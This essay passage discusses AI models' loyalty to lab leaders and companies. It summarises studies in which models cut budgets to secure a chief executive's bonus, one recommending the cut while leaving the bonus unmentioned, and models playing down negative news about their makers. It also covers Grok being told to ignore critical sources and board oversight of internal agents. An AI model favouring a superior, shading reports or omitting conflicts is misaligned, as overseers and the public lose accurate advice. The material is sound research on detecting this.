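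Staff may also talk to their colleagues less. OpenAI's researchers now use an internal help channel less, and one team ended the support sessions its staff used to run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. An Anthropic employee wrote that small favours between colleagues had each created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". People who will protest only if others join them need to know what their colleagues think, and they often find out in conversations like these.

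Threats to resign may also be less effective. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but a manager who agreed with that answer would be less afraid of losing a few people.

### The Loyalty Capture experiment

Replacing staff with AI systems makes a leader harder to restrain only if those systems do what the leader wants. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether models favour the person they report to. It asked eight models from eight labs to advise a fictional maker of cleaning chemicals, whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income (profit from ordinary business) reached $9.8 million.

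The facts about each investment stayed the same, but So and Imas changed two sentences in the model's standing instructions so that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The request named the same recipient as the instructions. The researchers also set the profit forecast either $40,000 above the bonus target or $30,000 below it. Every model had instructions to be objective and to consider long-term value.

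In some trials the model recommended how much to spend on a $75,000 research programme or an $80,000 marketing campaign. Cutting either would raise that year's profit and could secure the bonus. In other trials it advised on buying a $75,000 machine, as a placebo test, because the purchase would not affect operating income and so could not change the bonus. The experiment produced 5,757 responses. The table shows how much more of the research and marketing budgets the models cut when the forecast fell short of the target.

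| The model reported to | Extra cut when the bonus was at risk |
|---|---|
| The chief executive | 8.1 percentage points |
| The board | 3.5 percentage points |
| The outside auditor | 4.3 percentage points |

In the placebo test, the forecast made no detectable difference, whoever the model reported to. An adviser might reasonably respond to a profit shortfall whoever she works for, so the effect of reporting to the chief executive is the 3.8-point difference between his row and the auditor's, or about $3,000 of either budget. The evidence for this effect is weak, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 8.6 points and so includes zero. Five of the models cut significantly more for the chief executive when his bonus was at risk, but OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did not.

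A follow-up with four models that reported to the chief executive gives better evidence of favouritism, though not necessarily towards him. They cut 12.2 points more when his bonus was at risk than when it was not. The difference was 4.2 points when the bonus belonged to an executive they did not report to. But they also cut 13.6 points more when no bonus was at stake and the company risked missing the profit forecast it had given shareholders. The models may therefore have been acting to meet the company's targets as much as to protect the chief executive's pay.

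So and Imas also ran trials in which they told the models how much future value the research cut would destroy. The gap between models reporting to the chief executive and those reporting to the auditor was 7.8 points, mostly because the auditor's models became more reluctant to cut when the forecast fell short. So and Imas excluded DeepSeek R1 from this figure after seeing that its results went sharply the other way. With it included, the gap was 4.2 points.

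The models often openly gave the bonus as a reason. When it was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive were more likely than the auditor's models to treat the target as a goal, to calculate whether a cut would reach it, and to mention long-term value only to dismiss it. These results came from scoring by another model, and only the one about calculation held up reasonably well when So and Imas tried different judges and prompts. In one trial, a model wrote in its working notes that the bonus "should not be the primary driver", then recommended the cut to the chief executive without mentioning the bonus. So and Imas caution that an omission from a shorter text does not establish deliberate concealment.

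They also tried adding one instruction at a time to the prompts of four models that reported to the chief executive.

| Added instruction | Extra cut when the bonus was at risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9.7 points |
| An outside auditor will review the advice | 11.1 points |
| Consider all stakeholders | 10.3 points |
| State any conflicts of interest first | 7.3 points |
| This bonus is a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice | 1.9 points |

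The only instruction that clearly worked was the one that named the bonus. Its writer had to know about the conflict already and want to remove its influence. A chief executive who wanted favourable advice would leave that instruction out.

The experiment by So and Imas tested mostly small or older models on one kind of business decision. It had no human comparison group, so nobody knows whether a human financial analyst would have favoured the boss more than the models did. Nothing in the experiment was illegal or dangerous, and a model that trims a budget to help its supervisor might still refuse to hide a failed safety test from the board. In a real company, other people who read the model's advice might also question it.

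The method may be more useful to a lab than the numbers. Staff seldom have to choose between the leader and the mission, so an overseer may wait years to learn which they would choose. With a model, the overseer can write a thousand such choices and test it on them in an afternoon. A lab could give its internal agents the same safety results and ask for a release recommendation, changing only who receives the recommendation and what the chief executive wants.

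### Favouring the company and favouring its leader

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) studied whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. The models answered 25 kinds of question, such as whether a story was accurate or was a reason to boycott the company, and other models scored how favourable the answers were. They adjusted the analysis for how bad each story was and how generous each model was to companies in general.

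Finke and Casper found that models from four companies favoured their makers. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible favouritism, xAI's models scored about 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no such bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. At each of the four companies, the newest and most capable model was the least biased. That may be real progress, or newer models may be better at detecting that they are being tested.

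The companies may have trained this bias deliberately, or it may be a side effect of training on text that employees wrote. Finke and Casper also consider that models may have developed a goal of protecting their makers without anyone intending it. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Favouring a company is different from favouring its leader. Suppose a chief executive has hidden a failed safety test, and a board member asks the lab's model to summarise the test records. A model that favoured the leader would leave out the failure. One that favoured the company might report it to the board member, because the board could then fix the problem, but play it down to a journalist. A board could work quite well with a model that favours the company, though the public would have reason to complain.

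Two of the 25 questions were about how a story reflected on the chief executive and whether the company should change its leadership. Finke and Casper did not report results for individual questions, so the study is evidence only about loyalty to companies.

xAI provides better examples of favouring a leader. In February 2025 its co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that someone had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. He blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and xAI reversed the change. If he was right, a single employee could change how Grok publicly treated Musk without Musk asking. Grok also once consulted Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When Finke and Casper showed a newer version of Grok a blog post about this and asked how a user should respond, it answered that no changes were needed.

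### How AI could help a board

The same agents could make a leader easier to dismiss, because they own no shares and do not resign when a chief executive leaves. If agents could do half of the senior researchers' work, the loss from staff following the leader out would drop from 52 to 26 in the earlier worked example. If the board expected a 90% chance of an exodus, the expected harm needed to justify dismissal would then fall from 54.8 to 31.4.

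This helps the board only if the agents keep working for the lab after the chief executive leaves. A chief executive whose allies control the accounts and computers that run the agents could lock the directors out. A board preparing to dismiss a chief executive should find out who can cut off access to the agents, and have someone ready to take over those controls within an hour of the vote.

Agents can also reduce a lab's dependence on star researchers. An agent can record every experiment it runs, including the failures, so less of the lab's knowledge is in one person's head. But dependence might shift to the people who direct the agents. At the prices customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, while one at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, and the gap was growing. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly do the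 work of 1,000. Losing one of those 100 could hurt more than losing one of the 1,000, particularly if she chose which problems to work on.

Directors could also have AI agents of their own, so that they rely less on what executives tell them. At OpenAI, an agent that read internal records and reported directly to the safety committee might have alerted it to the AI agents' messages in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. How useful such an agent is would depend on who wrote its instructions and who could switch it off.

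### Rules for orders from a lab's own leaders

Developers can train models to refuse improper orders, including the developers' own. Anthropic commits to this in Claude's Constitution (2026), its description of how it wants its models to behave. The document says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and it wants Claude's refusal to be a check similar to theirs.

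Where Claude's instructions conflict on a question of safety, Anthropic gives its official decision-making processes the final say. An order from Dario Amodei that bypassed those processes should therefore carry less authority than a decision made through them. However, a chief executive usually has a lot of influence over official processes, and people he manages can revise the rules. The document also covers only Anthropic's mainline models for general use, so it may not apply to a specialised model that staff use internally.

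Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to take part in wrongdoing but, for now, not to report it to outsiders without authorisation, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement about when to do so. This is sensible, since a model that misread a situation could accuse innocent people. But if only the leader sees the refusal, nobody else is warned, and the leader can look for another way to get the work done.

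OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. The company's own fixed rules come first, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. An executive who typed a request into an ordinary product would have only a user's authority. But OpenAI writes the fixed rules, so an executive who could change them would have far more authority.

The Model Spec also forbids a model to pursue "an agenda of its own", and a passage that Finke and Casper quote forbids it to act directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed to. An employee committed to OpenAI's mission might go to the board on her own initiative, but a model that followed this rule would not. Neither passage covers conflicting orders from the chief executive and the board, though OpenAI could settle that by adding a sentence.

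Published rules are also weak evidence of how models behave. Finke and Casper found no public statements from Google, Meta or Alibaba about conflicts of interest in those companies' models, yet the models showed no bias towards their makers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed rules, but their models did show some bias.

### Who would check

An outsider who chatted with a model a few times would probably miss a bias as small as those Finke and Casper measured. Finding it takes a large test on the model that staff use, with the instructions they give it, but outsiders usually have access only to the public version.

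Ghaffary reported that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. Anthropic has already let outsiders examine some of its safety arguments, including METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR found this gap by reading the argument, but to find a hidden loyalty in a model, evaluators would also need the training records and a list of everyone who had changed the model's instructions.

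OpenAI argues that the law should require labs to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. This information would show how much of the work agents do, but not whose orders they follow. A lab could also require two people from different teams to approve any change to its internal agents' instructions, and send each refused request to a director. If evaluators' contracts are with the chief executive, he can end their access when they find something he dislikes. That would be harder if their contracts were with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.
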